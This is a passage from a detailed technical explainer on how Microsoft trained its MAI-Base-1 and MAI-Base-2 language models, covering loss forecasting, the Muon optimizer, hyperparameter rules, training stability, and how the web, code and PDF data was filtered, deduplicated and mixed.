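Near-duplicates are a harder problem. If a source contains ten slightly different versions of every exercise, a random 1 percent sample for the smallest rung will usually include at most one version of each. The small model then sees each sampled exercise 5.3 times, while the final model sees its variants 53 times in total. Microsoft AI suspected this kind of hidden repetition in the STEM-heavy mixture. Matching the number of passes would not reveal it, so the data still needs thorough deduplication.

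### The forecast for MAI-Base-2

The curve that the team uses to judge changes also predicts the finished model's loss when C is set to the full run's planned compute. An outside researcher described the predicted and final losses of MAI-Base-2 as almost identical.

How impressive that is depends on the size of the error. With the invented exponent of 0.05, a 1 percent error in the predicted loss corresponds to an error of about 22 percent in compute, and a 0.1 percent error corresponds to about 2 percent. Differences that look negligible on a chart of loss can be worth millions of dollars in chip time.

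Marin is a useful comparison because its developers announce a forecast before each big run and publish the loss live while the model trains. Dial reports that two earlier models finished within 1 percent of the target loss. One had 129 billion parameters (16 billion active) and trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the other had 67 billion parameters (2 billion active) and trained on 10 trillion. Each run took about 10²³ FLOPs, roughly a sixtieth of the compute of MAI-Base-1's main run. Good forecasts are thus possible outside the largest companies, although Marin's record does not cover runs as large as Microsoft's.

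Marin's forecasts are also easier to trust because anyone could read them before the result was known. Microsoft presented MAI-Base-2 after the run had ended, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of when it fixed the forecast and whether it revised the curve along the way.

If Microsoft did fix the forecast in advance, an accurate result is good evidence that the recipe worked at full size as it had in the small runs. Serious software faults, bad batches of data or a badly chosen learning rate would normally have pushed the loss above the curve. Microsoft has begun preparing MAI-Base-3, according to IT之家, and a curve that held for one large run gives the company a better basis for deciding how much compute to use for the next.

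Only comparisons with other models can show whether the recipe is efficient. A wasteful recipe can follow its own curve just as closely, since the curve only describes how that recipe improves with compute.

### From loss to abilities

Users care whether a model can fix a program or solve a problem, and loss predicts this only indirectly. Microsoft AI points out that the ability to understand and answer multiple-choice questions usually emerges at a surprisingly large scale during pre-training. Small models can therefore do poorly on a multiple-choice exam even if they have learned some of the facts it covers, while their loss falls steadily from rung to rung. This makes loss a better measure for a ladder, but a smooth loss curve does not show at what size a particular skill will appear.

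Formatting also affects exam scores. One set of mathematics problems requires the answer in a particular kind of box, and one set of programming problems mixes two line-ending conventions. After a change in its training data, a model may lose points over such details even though its mathematics or programming is no worse. Loss is less sensitive to them because the model makes each prediction from the correct preceding text, so one mistake doesn't carry over into later predictions.

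The same feature is a weakness for long tasks. A model in use has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole task without an error about 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it does so about 61 percent of the time. A modest improvement in prediction could therefore improve results a lot, or very little if the model is good at noticing and correcting its mistakes, and it is not possible to tell which from the loss.

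Post-training adds more uncertainty. The team chose part of its learning-rate schedule based on results after reinforcement learning, which suggests that it did not rely on pre-training loss alone. Microsoft AI calls it a "fundamental open challenge" to find the measurements during pre-training that best predict later performance.

### Tuning to the ladder's own tests

A ladder needs a single number to rank recipes. For MAI-Base-1, the team first compared each loss with that of a fixed reference model, averaged the results within five categories, and combined the categories as follows:

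score = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × STEM + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

A lower score is better. The weights reflect a decision about what the model is for, and they allow a gain in one area to outweigh a larger loss in another. A change that improved the coding result by 2 percent and worsened general knowledge by 5 percent would improve the score, because 0.5 × 2 is larger than 0.1 × 5. Coding counts ten times as much as multilingual text, so a change could pass the ladder even if it made the model noticeably worse in most of the world's languages.

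The larger risk comes from reusing the same tests. Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models on different mixtures of data and looked for the mixture with the best score. The best of thousands usually owes part of its score to luck, so its advantage tends to shrink on new tests. It may also suit the peculiarities of these tests. For example, some of the coding tests consist of Microsoft's own code and of sessions in which people programmed with earlier Microsoft models. A mixture chosen for low loss on such text may produce models that are especially good at predicting Microsoft's style of programming.

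Keeping the tests out of the training data does not prevent this, because the choice of data still depends on them. The effect matters most in comparisons with other companies. If Microsoft compared MAI-Base-2 with open-weight models on the test sets it had used to choose its data, only MAI-Base-2 had been tuned for them. A fairer comparison would use test sets that did not influence any decision.

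There is some evidence that MAI-Base-1's gains carried over to tests other than loss on the ladder's held-out sets. MAI-Thinking-1, the post-trained version of the model, scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to solve problems in real software projects. But these scores came after a long course of reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and programming, so they cannot show how much the choices made on the ladder contributed.

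## The optimizer, the learning-rate rules and training stability

Comparisons on the scaling ladder are fair only if each model trains with settings that suit its size. Most of those settings belong to the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters based on its errors.

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the backward pass works out the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if a given parameter increased. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

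w ← w − η × g

Here w is a parameter, g its gradient and η the learning rate. If the rate is too low, the run ends before the model has learned all it could, and if it is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss can jump. Some gradients in a large network are thousands of times larger than others, so no single rate suits every parameter.

### AdamW

AdamW, for years the usual optimizer for language models, deals with this by scaling each parameter's step separately. It keeps two running averages per parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square:

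m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × (m ÷ (√v + ε) + λw)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of old gradients on the averages fades, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The term λw is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. The full method also corrects both averages during the first steps.

Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another a steady gradient of 1. The ratio m ÷ √v is 1 for both, so both move by about η per step. If a third parameter's gradient keeps switching between 1 and −1, its m stays near zero and it hardly moves.

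AdamW does not account for most parameters belonging to matrices. A layer multiplies a vector by a matrix, so the effect of changing one matrix entry depends on the changes to the others. Thousands of small changes can push the output in the same direction and add up to a large change in the output.

### How Muon computes an update

Muon works on whole matrices. Sun (2025), in *From Muon to Gradient Clipping*, credits the idea to Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, one step goes as follows:

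1. Muon adds the new gradient to a fading sum of earlier ones, called the momentum: M ← μM + G. A typical μ is 0.95.
2. Any matrix can be written as M = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the input, the columns of U are the matching directions in the output, and the diagonal matrix S holds a strength for each pair, called a singular value.
3. Muon sets all the strengths to 1, which leaves U Vᵀ.
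4. It updates the weights: W ← W − η U Vᵀ.

A two-by-two example shows the effect. Let the momentum be

M = [3, 0; 4, 5],

with a semicolon between the rows. Its singular values are √45 and √5, or 6.71 and 2.24, so one direction is three times as strong as the other. The stronger one links the input direction (1, 1)/√2 to the output direction (1, 3)/√10. The weaker one links (1, −1)/√2 to (3, −1)/√10. Multiplying each output direction by its input direction and adding the two results gives

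U Vᵀ = [0.894, −0.447; 0.447, 0.894].

Both singular values of this matrix are 1. The top right entry was zero in M and is now −0.447, because Muon balances directions and not individual entries. On its first step, AdamW would reduce the same gradient to its signs, [1, 0; 1, 1]. The singular values of that matrix are 1.62 and 0.62, so the update is still 2.6 times as strong in one direction as in the other.

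The mathematical case for U Vᵀ starts with the approximate change in loss from a small update ΔW, which Sun gives as Tr(GᵀΔW). This is the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of the update. If no singular value of the update may exceed η, −η U Vᵀ lowers the loss most, by η times the sum of the gradient's singular values. In the example, with M as the gradient, the reduction is 8.94η. Limiting the update's singular values is sensible because it ensures that the update changes the layer's output by at most η times the length of the input vector.

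Computing U, S and V exactly for every large matrix at every step would be slow. Muon uses a Newton-Schulz iteration instead, which needs only matrix multiplications, the operation that AI chips do best. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries (7.07 here), so that no singular value exceeds 1. Then it repeats a formula. The simplest version is

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

Each round leaves U and V alone and changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. In the example, five rounds are enough:

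| Round | Stronger direction | Weaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.829 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Real gradients have many directions that are much weaker. A singular value that starts at 0.01 would reach only 0.08 after five rounds. The usual version of Muon therefore adds a fifth-power term and changes the coefficients, which brings the same value to about 0.70 in five rounds. The singular values never settle exactly at 1, but making them roughly equal works well enough in practice.

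Muon stores one running value per parameter where AdamW stores two. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the second value would take up 11.2 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. But Muon needs the whole matrix to compute an update, which is harder when the matrix is split across chips. Developers usually keep AdamW for the parameters that don't act as ordinary weight matrices, such as the token vectors.

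### The evidence for Muon at scale

Muon first did well on small language models, and larger ones required two changes, the first of which was weight decay. Muon's updates don't shrink when the gradients do, so without decay the weights can keep growing. With a decay constant λ of 0.1, no singular value of a weight matrix can grow past 10, because at that size the decay cancels the largest possible update.

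The other change was to scale the update according to the shape of the matrix. A typical entry of U Vᵀ is about 1 divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side. The token vector is 1,024 wide at the bottom of the MAI-Base-1 ladder and 6,656 wide at the top, and for square matrices of those widths a typical entry is about 1/32 and 1/82. Multiplying the update by the square root of the longer side removes this difference, so a given learning rate has roughly the same effect in every layer.

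With these changes, scaling experiments indicated that Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. The researchers then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. They measured the twofold gain near the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, but developers often train far past that ratio, as Microsoft AI did with MAI-Base-1.

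*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), by the company Essential AI, argues for Muon on different grounds, namely how well it works with large batches. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and lets more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size, the critical batch size, the extra tokens add little to each step. Essential AI found that Muon still uses data efficiently well beyond that size, and more efficiently than AdamW. Le Monde Informatique reports that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 chips. A developer with that many chips wants large batches to keep them busy, so an optimizer that handles large batches well can shorten the run even if it saves few FLOPs.

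Other results are less favourable. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that many comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. When they tuned every optimizer separately, the speed-up from matrix-based methods such as Muon fell from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The scaling ladder is meant to detect gains that shrink in this way as models grow. The result may not hold for MAI-Base-2, which is a mixture of experts and far larger than any model in the study.

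A Muon step takes longer than an AdamW step, so it also matters whether the two are compared by steps or by time. Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* compares them over equal time. The AdamW run has 50,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 105 billion tokens in all, and the Muon run has as many steps as fit into the same time. Both runs also finish lowering their learning rates. Loss usually drops as the rate comes down, so stopping one run partway through would make its optimizer look worse than it is.

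Microsoft adopted Muon for MAI-Base-2 to make training more stable and efficient than with AdamW, according to Le Monde Informatique, and had to adapt it to limit traffic between chips. The company reports an overall compute-efficiency gain of 6.3 to 12.7 times over MAI-Base-1, but that covers every change between the two models. Even if Muon doubled efficiency, most of the gain would have come from the other changes, which would account for a factor of 3.2 to 6.4, assuming the gains multiply. If Muon contributed a factor of only 1.1, the other changes would account for 5.7 to 11.5.

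### Rules for the settings

A team can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but it gets only one attempt at the full run. Microsoft reportedly chose the main settings for MAI-Base-2 by rule:

- The learning rate depends on the number of tokens per parameter and the number of steps.
- The learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large calls for twice the rate.
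- Weight decay follows a rule of its own.
- The amount of dropout depends on the number of active parameters.

The first rule includes tokens per parameter because small test runs and full runs can differ greatly in this ratio, as they did for MAI-Base-1. A learning rate tuned in the tests could easily have been wrong for the main run even if the model had been the same size. The number of steps matters separately because the same amount of text can be split into many small batches or a few large ones.

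The square-root rule follows if the optimizer keeps the size of its steps fixed at a given learning rate, as AdamW and Muon roughly do, and if most of each step is noise from the random choice of text. If the batch is four times as large and the total number of tokens stays the same, training takes a quarter as many steps. Averaging over four times as much text halves the noise relative to the useful signal, so the useful part of each step doubles. Doubling the learning rate doubles it again, so a quarter as many steps make the same total progress. The total noise also stays the same, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. A quarter as many steps would halve it, but each step is twice as long.

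The rule stops working once the batch is so large that little noise remains, because the useful part of a step can't exceed the whole step. Raising the learning rate past that point mostly adds risk.

Weight decay needs a rule because its effect depends on the learning rate. It multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the effect of an old update fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate η of 0.0002 and a weight decay λ of 0.1 (invented values), that is 50,000 steps. If the batch size quadruples and the learning rate doubles, the fading takes 25,000 steps, but those steps cover twice as many tokens as the original 50,000. Keeping the number of tokens the same would require doubling λ as well.

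Dropout sets a random share of the values inside the network to zero during training and scales up the rest to compensate. At a rate of 0.1, about one value in ten becomes zero and the others grow by 11 percent. The network can't rely on any single value, which makes it harder to memorise the training text. Developers of large language models often don't use dropout, because a model trained on most of its text only once has little chance to memorise it. But Microsoft repeats its best sources, and larger models overfit repeated text more readily. That would explain why dropout depends on active parameters, and suggests that larger models get more of it.

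The Chinese company StepFun published comparable rules for AdamW in 2025, which it fitted to about 3,700 training runs:

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

B = 0.58 × D^0.571

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and B the batch size in tokens. With four times as many parameters and the same data, the learning rate falls to 37 percent of its earlier value. With four times as much data and the same model, the batch size grows 2.2-fold and the learning rate 1.53-fold. The square-root rule would predict a 1.49-fold increase from the larger batch alone, which is nearly all of the increase in the learning rate. Two companies using different optimizers thus arrived at similar relationships between batch size and learning rate. The constants don't carry over to Muon, whose updates have a different size.

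Essential AI relies more on theory. It uses the maximal update parametrization, or muP, a set of formulas that adjust initial weights and learning rates to a network's width so that the best settings for a narrow model are close to the best for a wide one. The match isn't exact, so the company searches for the best settings again as models grow, over a narrower range each time. Developers therefore commonly use rules for the learning rate and batch size, whether they derive them from theory or fit them to experiments. A rule that ties dropout to active parameters is much less common, and makes most sense for a developer that expects to repeat training data.

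### Why large runs become unstable

Loss normally falls slowly, with small wobbles. In an unstable run it suddenly shoots up, then recovers over many steps or not at all. Good settings make this less likely but can't rule it out. A long run has more steps in which something can go wrong, and a deep network passes an error through more layers. Chips also calculate with few digits to save time. Bernstein (2025) points out in *Modular Manifolds* that numbers that grow too large or too small cause trouble well before they exceed what the chip can represent, because the size of an update relative to the weights strongly affects how fast the network learns.

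Attention is a common source of instability. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, and softmax turns scores of 2 and 1 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If both scores grow tenfold, the weights become 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the gradient that could correct them is over 4,000 times weaker. This leaves the head stuck on a single token, which researchers call entropy collapse. Scores can grow quickly because doubling both the query and key matrices quadruples them.

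Muon seems to make this worse. Sun notes that applying the original version directly to the query and key matrices can make training extremely unstable or even cause it to collapse. Moonshot AI addressed the problem in its Kimi K2 model with QK-clipping. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this method among the ways to prevent excessive attention scores. When a head's largest score exceeds a limit, QK-clipping shrinks both matrices. With a limit of 100 and a largest score of 400, it would halve each matrix.

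Microsoft AI limited the attention scores in MAI-Base-1 by normalising every query and key to a fixed length. Each has 128 numbers, so with the usual scaling and no learned adjustment, a score can't exceed √128, or about 11.3, however large the weights grow. The network also normalises the input and output of each attention and feed-forward block, which limits how much any block can add to the running total.

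The final scores for the 200,019 tokens in the vocabulary can also drift. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the loss doesn't change if 1,000 is added to all of them, and it doesn't correct the drift. Scores that grow large lose numerical precision. One remedy is z-loss, a penalty on large output scores that Marin's diverging runs lacked. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares z-loss with weight decay, a soft cap on the scores, and two methods that keep the average of the output vectors near zero. It tests models of 16 million to 221 million parameters, each at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Earlier work found that recipes that keep small models stable across a wide range of learning rates also tend to be stable at large scale, so this test can look for instability before a long run using little compute.

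Other faults are harder to foresee. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* describes work that traced one failure to rounding errors in FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. The errors were biased in one direction, so instead of cancelling out they corrupted the weight updates.

The router is an additional weak point in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny change in its scores can send a token to different experts. Meituan, the Chinese company that developed LongCat-Flash, monitors how similar the router's weights for different experts become. It also compares the gradient of the balancing penalty with that of the prediction loss, because too strong a penalty would make the router assign tokens only to balance the load across experts.

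### Clipping gradients inside the network

The standard protection against a bad batch is to clip the whole gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit, the optimizer scales it down to that limit. With a limit of 1 and a gradient of length 50, every entry shrinks 50-fold, including those from ordinary text. Clipping prevents a huge step but doesn't change the gradient's direction.

Under Muon, direction matters most, because dividing a matrix by 50 doesn't change its U Vᵀ. Clipping still protects the momentum, however. If ordinary gradients have length 1 and all point the same way, they build up a momentum of 20 when μ is 0.95. An unclipped gradient of length 50 would outweigh them for about 18 steps. Clipped to length 1, it would count no more than any other batch's gradient.

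For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft reportedly also clips the gradients of activations, the values that pass between layers. During the backward pass, each token has its own activation gradients, which exist before the tokens' contributions to a weight matrix's gradient are summed. Clipping at this stage can therefore limit the effect of one bad token without shrinking the contributions of the others. For example, if 1,000 tokens have contributions of length 1 in random directions, their sum has a length of about 32. A single faulty token with a contribution of 1,000 would overwhelm them, but if clipping reduced it to 10, the other tokens would still dominate the update. Clipping would also stop the oversized signal from growing further as it passes back through the earlier layers.

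Clipping can make the model learn less from useful text, because a large gradient can come either from a fault or from a rare, informative passage that the model predicted badly. A tighter limit would let fewer faults through but would slow learning on the text the model predicts worst.

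## The training data

Clipping limits the damage from a bad passage in a batch, but it is better to keep such passages out. Microsoft AI discarded the great majority of the web pages it collected. Its June 2026 report describes how it prepared the data for MAI-Base-1, from the first crawl to the final mixture. Microsoft has released much less about the data for MAI-Base-2.

### Permission to use a page

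The text for MAI-Base-1 came from web pages, PDFs on the web, books and journals, and public code on GitHub. Microsoft AI processed all of it in-house and used no open-source training sets. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The team also excluded sites on the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for piracy and counterfeiting, and sources that violate Microsoft's policies. It bought some datasets and reached direct agreements with some publishers. It excluded private customer data unless users had opted in or an agreement covered the use.

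In his June keynote, published by Microsoft AI, Suleyman promised customers clean, commercially licensed data. WinBuzzer's *Training Details For Microsoft New In-House AI Models* (2026) disputes that description because the training data included public web pages and Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. A site that allows crawlers has not necessarily licensed its text for training. The archive also goes back many years, so it may include pages that publishers have since closed to crawlers. Microsoft AI's technical report describes the data more carefully, as a mixture of publicly available and licensed material.

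Outsiders can't check the training data source by source, because Microsoft AI keeps the full list of datasets and suppliers private, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. However, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the company placed that model on the EU market. A product based on MAI-Base-2 would also need a summary, including the amount of each type of data, such as text and images.

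### From the crawl to readable text

The table follows the pages from Microsoft's own crawler.

| Stage | Pages left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Crawled and converted to text | 1,200 |
| After filters for policy, adult content, blocked sites and overlap with the PDFs | 794 |
| After removal of exact copies | 423 |
| After removal of near-copies | 190 |
| English pages among these | 73.4 |
| General English pages after quality filtering | 4.6 |

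Common Crawl, the archive at the centre of the licensing dispute, went through the same process. It supplied only 24.2 billion pages after deduplication, but it accounted for 2.8 billion, or 38 percent, of the 7.4 billion general English pages that passed the quality filters.

Web pages are written in HTML, which mixes the text with menus, advertisements and formatting instructions. The team extracted the text from most pages with Trafilatura, an open-source tool. Trafilatura sometimes loses equations and program code, which are among the most valuable content for a model that will later learn to reason, so the team built its own extractor for science and engineering pages. The extractor converts equations to a common notation and splits each page into sections. A language model then marks each section "keep" or "remove", but can't add or rewrite anything.

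Cleaning text sometimes made it worse for training. Models trained on Wikipedia's raw markup did better than models trained on stripped-down versions, even though the markup is about three times as long as the plain text, probably because the stripping had damaged tables and information boxes.

PDFs are harder to convert because many are only pictures of pages. The team started with about 10 billion PDFs, kept 620 million, and ran those through Microsoft's text-recognition service. After deduplication, the PDFs supplied about 3.65 trillion tokens, half of them in English.

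### Scoring quality

The team used classifiers to rate the quality of billions of pages. A small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family first turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Other models used the embedding to score the page on properties such as factual reliability, writing quality, information density and educational value. A final model combined these scores into one quality score, and the team dropped the lowest-scoring 70 percent of English pages.

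Simple rules about word counts, punctuation and repeated phrases removed many more pages. If the 70 percent cut applied to all 73.4 billion English pages, it left about 22 billion, and the later steps removed almost four-fifths of those.

Such rules tend to reject pages full of numbers and symbols, so the team used separate rules for science pages. Seven classifiers identified each page's subject, and others estimated its educational value and whether its level was high school, undergraduate or graduate. This produced 680 billion tokens of English science and engineering text, of which only 76 billion were mathematics. A larger Qwen model assessed the quality of web pages about programming, following instructions that the team had tuned on about 2,000 human labels.

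A strict quality threshold has a cost. With less text left, the model has to repeat more of it during a long run.

### Removing duplicates

To find exact copies, the team converted each page to lower case, trimmed the spaces and computed a short fingerprint of the text. Identical pages have identical fingerprints. This step removed 47 percent of the pages that had passed the filters.

Near-copies need a measure of similarity. One can list the short word sequences in each of two pages, A and B, and compute

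J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences in both pages divided by the number in either. Two pages with 1,000 different sequences each, 900 of them shared, have a J of 900 ÷ 1,100, or 0.82. That is just above Microsoft AI's threshold of 0.8, so one of them would go. With 850 shared sequences, J would be 0.74 and both would stay.

Comparing 423 billion pages in pairs would take about 9 × 10²² comparisons. The team avoided this with a method called MinHash. A hash function assigns every word sequence a number that looks random, and the method stores the smallest number found on each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number is exactly J. Repeating this with other hash functions gives each page a list of numbers, which a second method, locality-sensitive hashing, divides into b groups of r numbers. The system compares two pages only if they agree on at least one whole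 group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

With ten groups of ten numbers (an invented setting), the system would catch 99 percent of pairs with a J of 0.9, 68 percent of pairs at 0.8, and only 1 percent at 0.5. The chance of catching a pair therefore rises gradually with J instead of jumping at a threshold, and some near-copies always remain.

Other duplicates share few exact phrases. Some sites generate huge numbers of pages from one template, such as calculator pages that differ only in the numbers. The team reduced each page to its most frequent tokens and compared pages by those tokens. Thousands of students have also independently written nearly the same solution to the same programming exercise. For these, the team compared embeddings and kept a limited number of solutions from each cluster.

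When the same text appeared in two datasets, Microsoft AI kept only the copy in the dataset that ranked higher on a fixed list. Adding a new dataset near the top of the list can therefore remove text from the datasets below it. The new dataset may then look valuable in an experiment even if it added nothing new to the collection.

### Removing test questions

When answers to public tests leak into the training data, they can distort a team's experiments as well as a model's final scores. Microsoft AI found, for example, that data chosen to improve programming also raised scores on obscure general knowledge, and attributed the increase to leaked answers.

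The team excluded all material from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, and from its mirrors. It then searched all its sources for matching runs of 20 words or tokens, with a similarity threshold of 80 percent. From the GitHub data it also removed every pull request (a proposed change to a program) that appears in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair. Microsoft AI calls these methods imperfect. A translated or reworded test question shares few 20-word runs with the original, so it can easily go undetected.

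### Choosing the mixture

The cleaned collection for MAI-Base-1 had 29.2 trillion tokens, close to the 30 trillion in the main run, but the team did not use every token exactly once.

| Source | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 15.8% | 2.17 |
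| Other web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Code makes up more than half of the training data, which fits a score in which coding counts for half. Finished programs are less than half of the code. About 4.5 trillion of the distinct tokens are commits, the saved changes in a project's history. For each commit, the model receives the files as they were before the change, but the loss counts only its predictions of the change, which trains it directly to edit code.

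To find these shares, the team first tested sources one at a time. It raised one dataset to half of the mixture, trained a small model from scratch, and measured the effect on each held-out set. It also looked for correlations among the several thousand small models trained on varied mixtures. More PDFs, mathematics and science pages lowered the loss on a set of graduate physics problems, while general web text made little difference and extra code did not seem to help.

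No data mixture is best at everything. In one set of experiments, the team trained 183 models at three sizes on 61 mixtures of web pages, code and other data. Among the best mixtures, a lower loss on code always came with a higher loss on web pages, so the team needed its single weighted score to choose among them.

The team had too many datasets (hundreds) to try every combination, so it grouped them into about ten categories and alternated between two searches. In the local search, it fixed each category's share of the training data and varied the mix within one category, for example the balance between code files, commits and pull requests. In the global search, it fixed the mix within each category and varied the categories' shares.

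A limit of eight passes through any dataset constrained both searches. The number of passes is

R = w × D ÷ U,

where w is the dataset's share of the mixture, D the length of the run in tokens and U the number of distinct tokens in the dataset. With 0.3 trillion tokens of mathematics and a run of 30 trillion, the limit allows mathematics a share of at most 8 percent.

After the main run, Microsoft AI trained the model on a further 3.55 trillion tokens from the same collection, concentrating on its best parts. Code stayed at 55 percent, science and mathematics rose to 35 percent, and everything else fell to 10 percent.

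### The 50 trillion tokens of MAI-Base-2

Microsoft reports that for MAI-Base-2 it improved its quality classifiers, page parsing and deduplication, and added more web content. These changes are probably related, because MAI-Base-1 used only about half of its general web text, and better tools for extracting and sorting pages would make more of it worth using.

MAI-Base-2 has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026. The books and journals collected for MAI-Base-1 already ran to that month, but its PDFs stopped in December 2025, its web pages in September 2025 and its GitHub code in June 2025.

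The run used about 50 trillion tokens:

| Data for MAI-Base-2 | Training tokens (trillions) | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Multimodal (images with text) | 10 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Total | 50 | 24.5 | 2.04 |

The rule C ≈ 6ND gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for 50 trillion tokens and 80 billion active parameters, which is nearly four times the compute of MAI-Base-1's main run. The ratio of tokens to active parameters fell from about 865 for MAI-Base-1 to 625 for MAI-Base-2.

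Press accounts put image-related data at 18 percent, although 10 trillion out of 50 trillion tokens is 20 percent. Rounding can explain the difference. If the model saw the 4.5 trillion multimodal tokens exactly twice, that would be 9 trillion training tokens, which is 18 percent of 50 trillion and rounds to "about 10". The 18 percent may instead refer to distinct tokens, since 4.5 trillion is 18.4 percent of 24.5 trillion.

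MAI-Base-2 had 20 trillion distinct text tokens, fewer than the 29.2 trillion of its smaller predecessor, MAI-Base-1. But the MAI-Base-1 figure counts everything in the collection, including 7.6 trillion tokens of multilingual text that the training run never reached. MAI-Base-1 could have trained on at most 16.9 trillion distinct tokens. If Microsoft's figure for MAI-Base-2 counts only text that the model trained on, the amount of distinct training text grew by at least 3 trillion tokens. Stricter deduplication would also lower the count without removing much information.

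### What repetition costs

MAI-Base-1 averaged 1.03 passes, which understates how much of its training data was repeated. Its 30-trillion-token run included no more than 16.9 trillion distinct tokens, so at least 13.1 trillion, or 44 percent, were repeats. For MAI-Base-2, the share is at least 51 percent.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in 2023 with about 400 training runs and fitted a formula for the value of a repeated collection:

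effective tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15.4))]

U is again the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes. Two passes over a collection are worth 1.97 times its size in new text. At 5.28 passes, the average for mathematics in MAI-Base-1, the collection is worth 4.74 times its size, about 10 percent less than if all the text were new. The eighth pass is worth about two-thirds as much as the same amount of new text.

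By this formula, an average of two passes over the data harms MAI-Base-2 very little. The estimate is probably optimistic, because repetition hurts larger models more and the largest model used to derive the formula had 9 billion parameters. Repetition may explain why the STEM-heavy mixture from an earlier generation of Microsoft AI's models lost its lead at 23 billion active parameters, though the narrow subject range of its near-duplicate texts may also have contributed.

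Longer runs repeat scarce sources more often. If MAI-Base-2 had used the same 0.3 trillion tokens of mathematics, at the same share of its 40 trillion text tokens, it would have gone through them about seven times, close to the old limit of eight. To avoid that, Microsoft had to find more mathematics or give it a smaller share. Matching the full run's repetition on the small rungs of the scaling ladder shows the harm from repetition before the full run.

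Microsoft AI also looked for signs of memorisation in MAI-Base-1. It compared two checkpoints from the main run and calculated how much of the improvement on each source came from tokens with a loss below 0.01, meaning the model gave them a probability above 99 percent. A large share suggests that the model is memorising passages or that the text is highly repetitive. The team set a lower maximum number of passes over such sources in the later training stage. It also used dropout at a rate of 0.15.

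### No distillation, and no synthetic text in MAI-Base-1

Microsoft does not distil from other companies' models at any stage of training. For MAI-Base-1, it also set a rule on synthetic data: "We choose not to use language-model-generated synthetic data for pre-training." This excludes even text from Microsoft's own models. The team did use self-distillation during the reinforcement learning of MAI-Thinking-1, so that model has learned from the outputs of its own model family.

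Both rules concern the text that the model learns from. Other companies' models still influenced the choice of that text, since Qwen models computed the embeddings and judged the programming pages.

Suleyman's general refusal to distil covers MAI-Base-2, but it is unclear whether Microsoft also kept synthetic text out of the model's pre-training data. Any synthetic text is most likely to be in image descriptions. Developers often have a model write these because human-written captions on the web are short and frequently leave out what the picture shows. Microsoft could have collected trillions of multimodal tokens without model-written captions, since web pages and PDFs contain pictures next to human text, but it would have to confirm this before anyone could assume it.

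Microsoft AI's main argument for the policy is that models learn abilities faster by imitation, but those abilities are less steerable and robust, and so make a poorer starting point for long reinforcement learning. This is plausible, because a student model can copy the form of a good answer without learning the skill behind it. A proper test would give the same reinforcement learning to two models that differ only in whether their training data included distilled data, then compare them. Microsoft AI presents the idea as a design principle.

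The commercial argument is easier to check. Many AI companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, so buyers concerned about legal claims have one less risk to consider if their supplier has never done this. Questions about web licences remain open.

One argument against the policy is that Microsoft AI had only a small stock of good mathematics. A language model could have rewritten it as new exercises, explanations and worked solutions, which might have taught MAI-Base-2 more than a fifth pass through the originals. The rewriting could also have introduced errors, but computers can check results more easily in mathematics and code than in other subjects.

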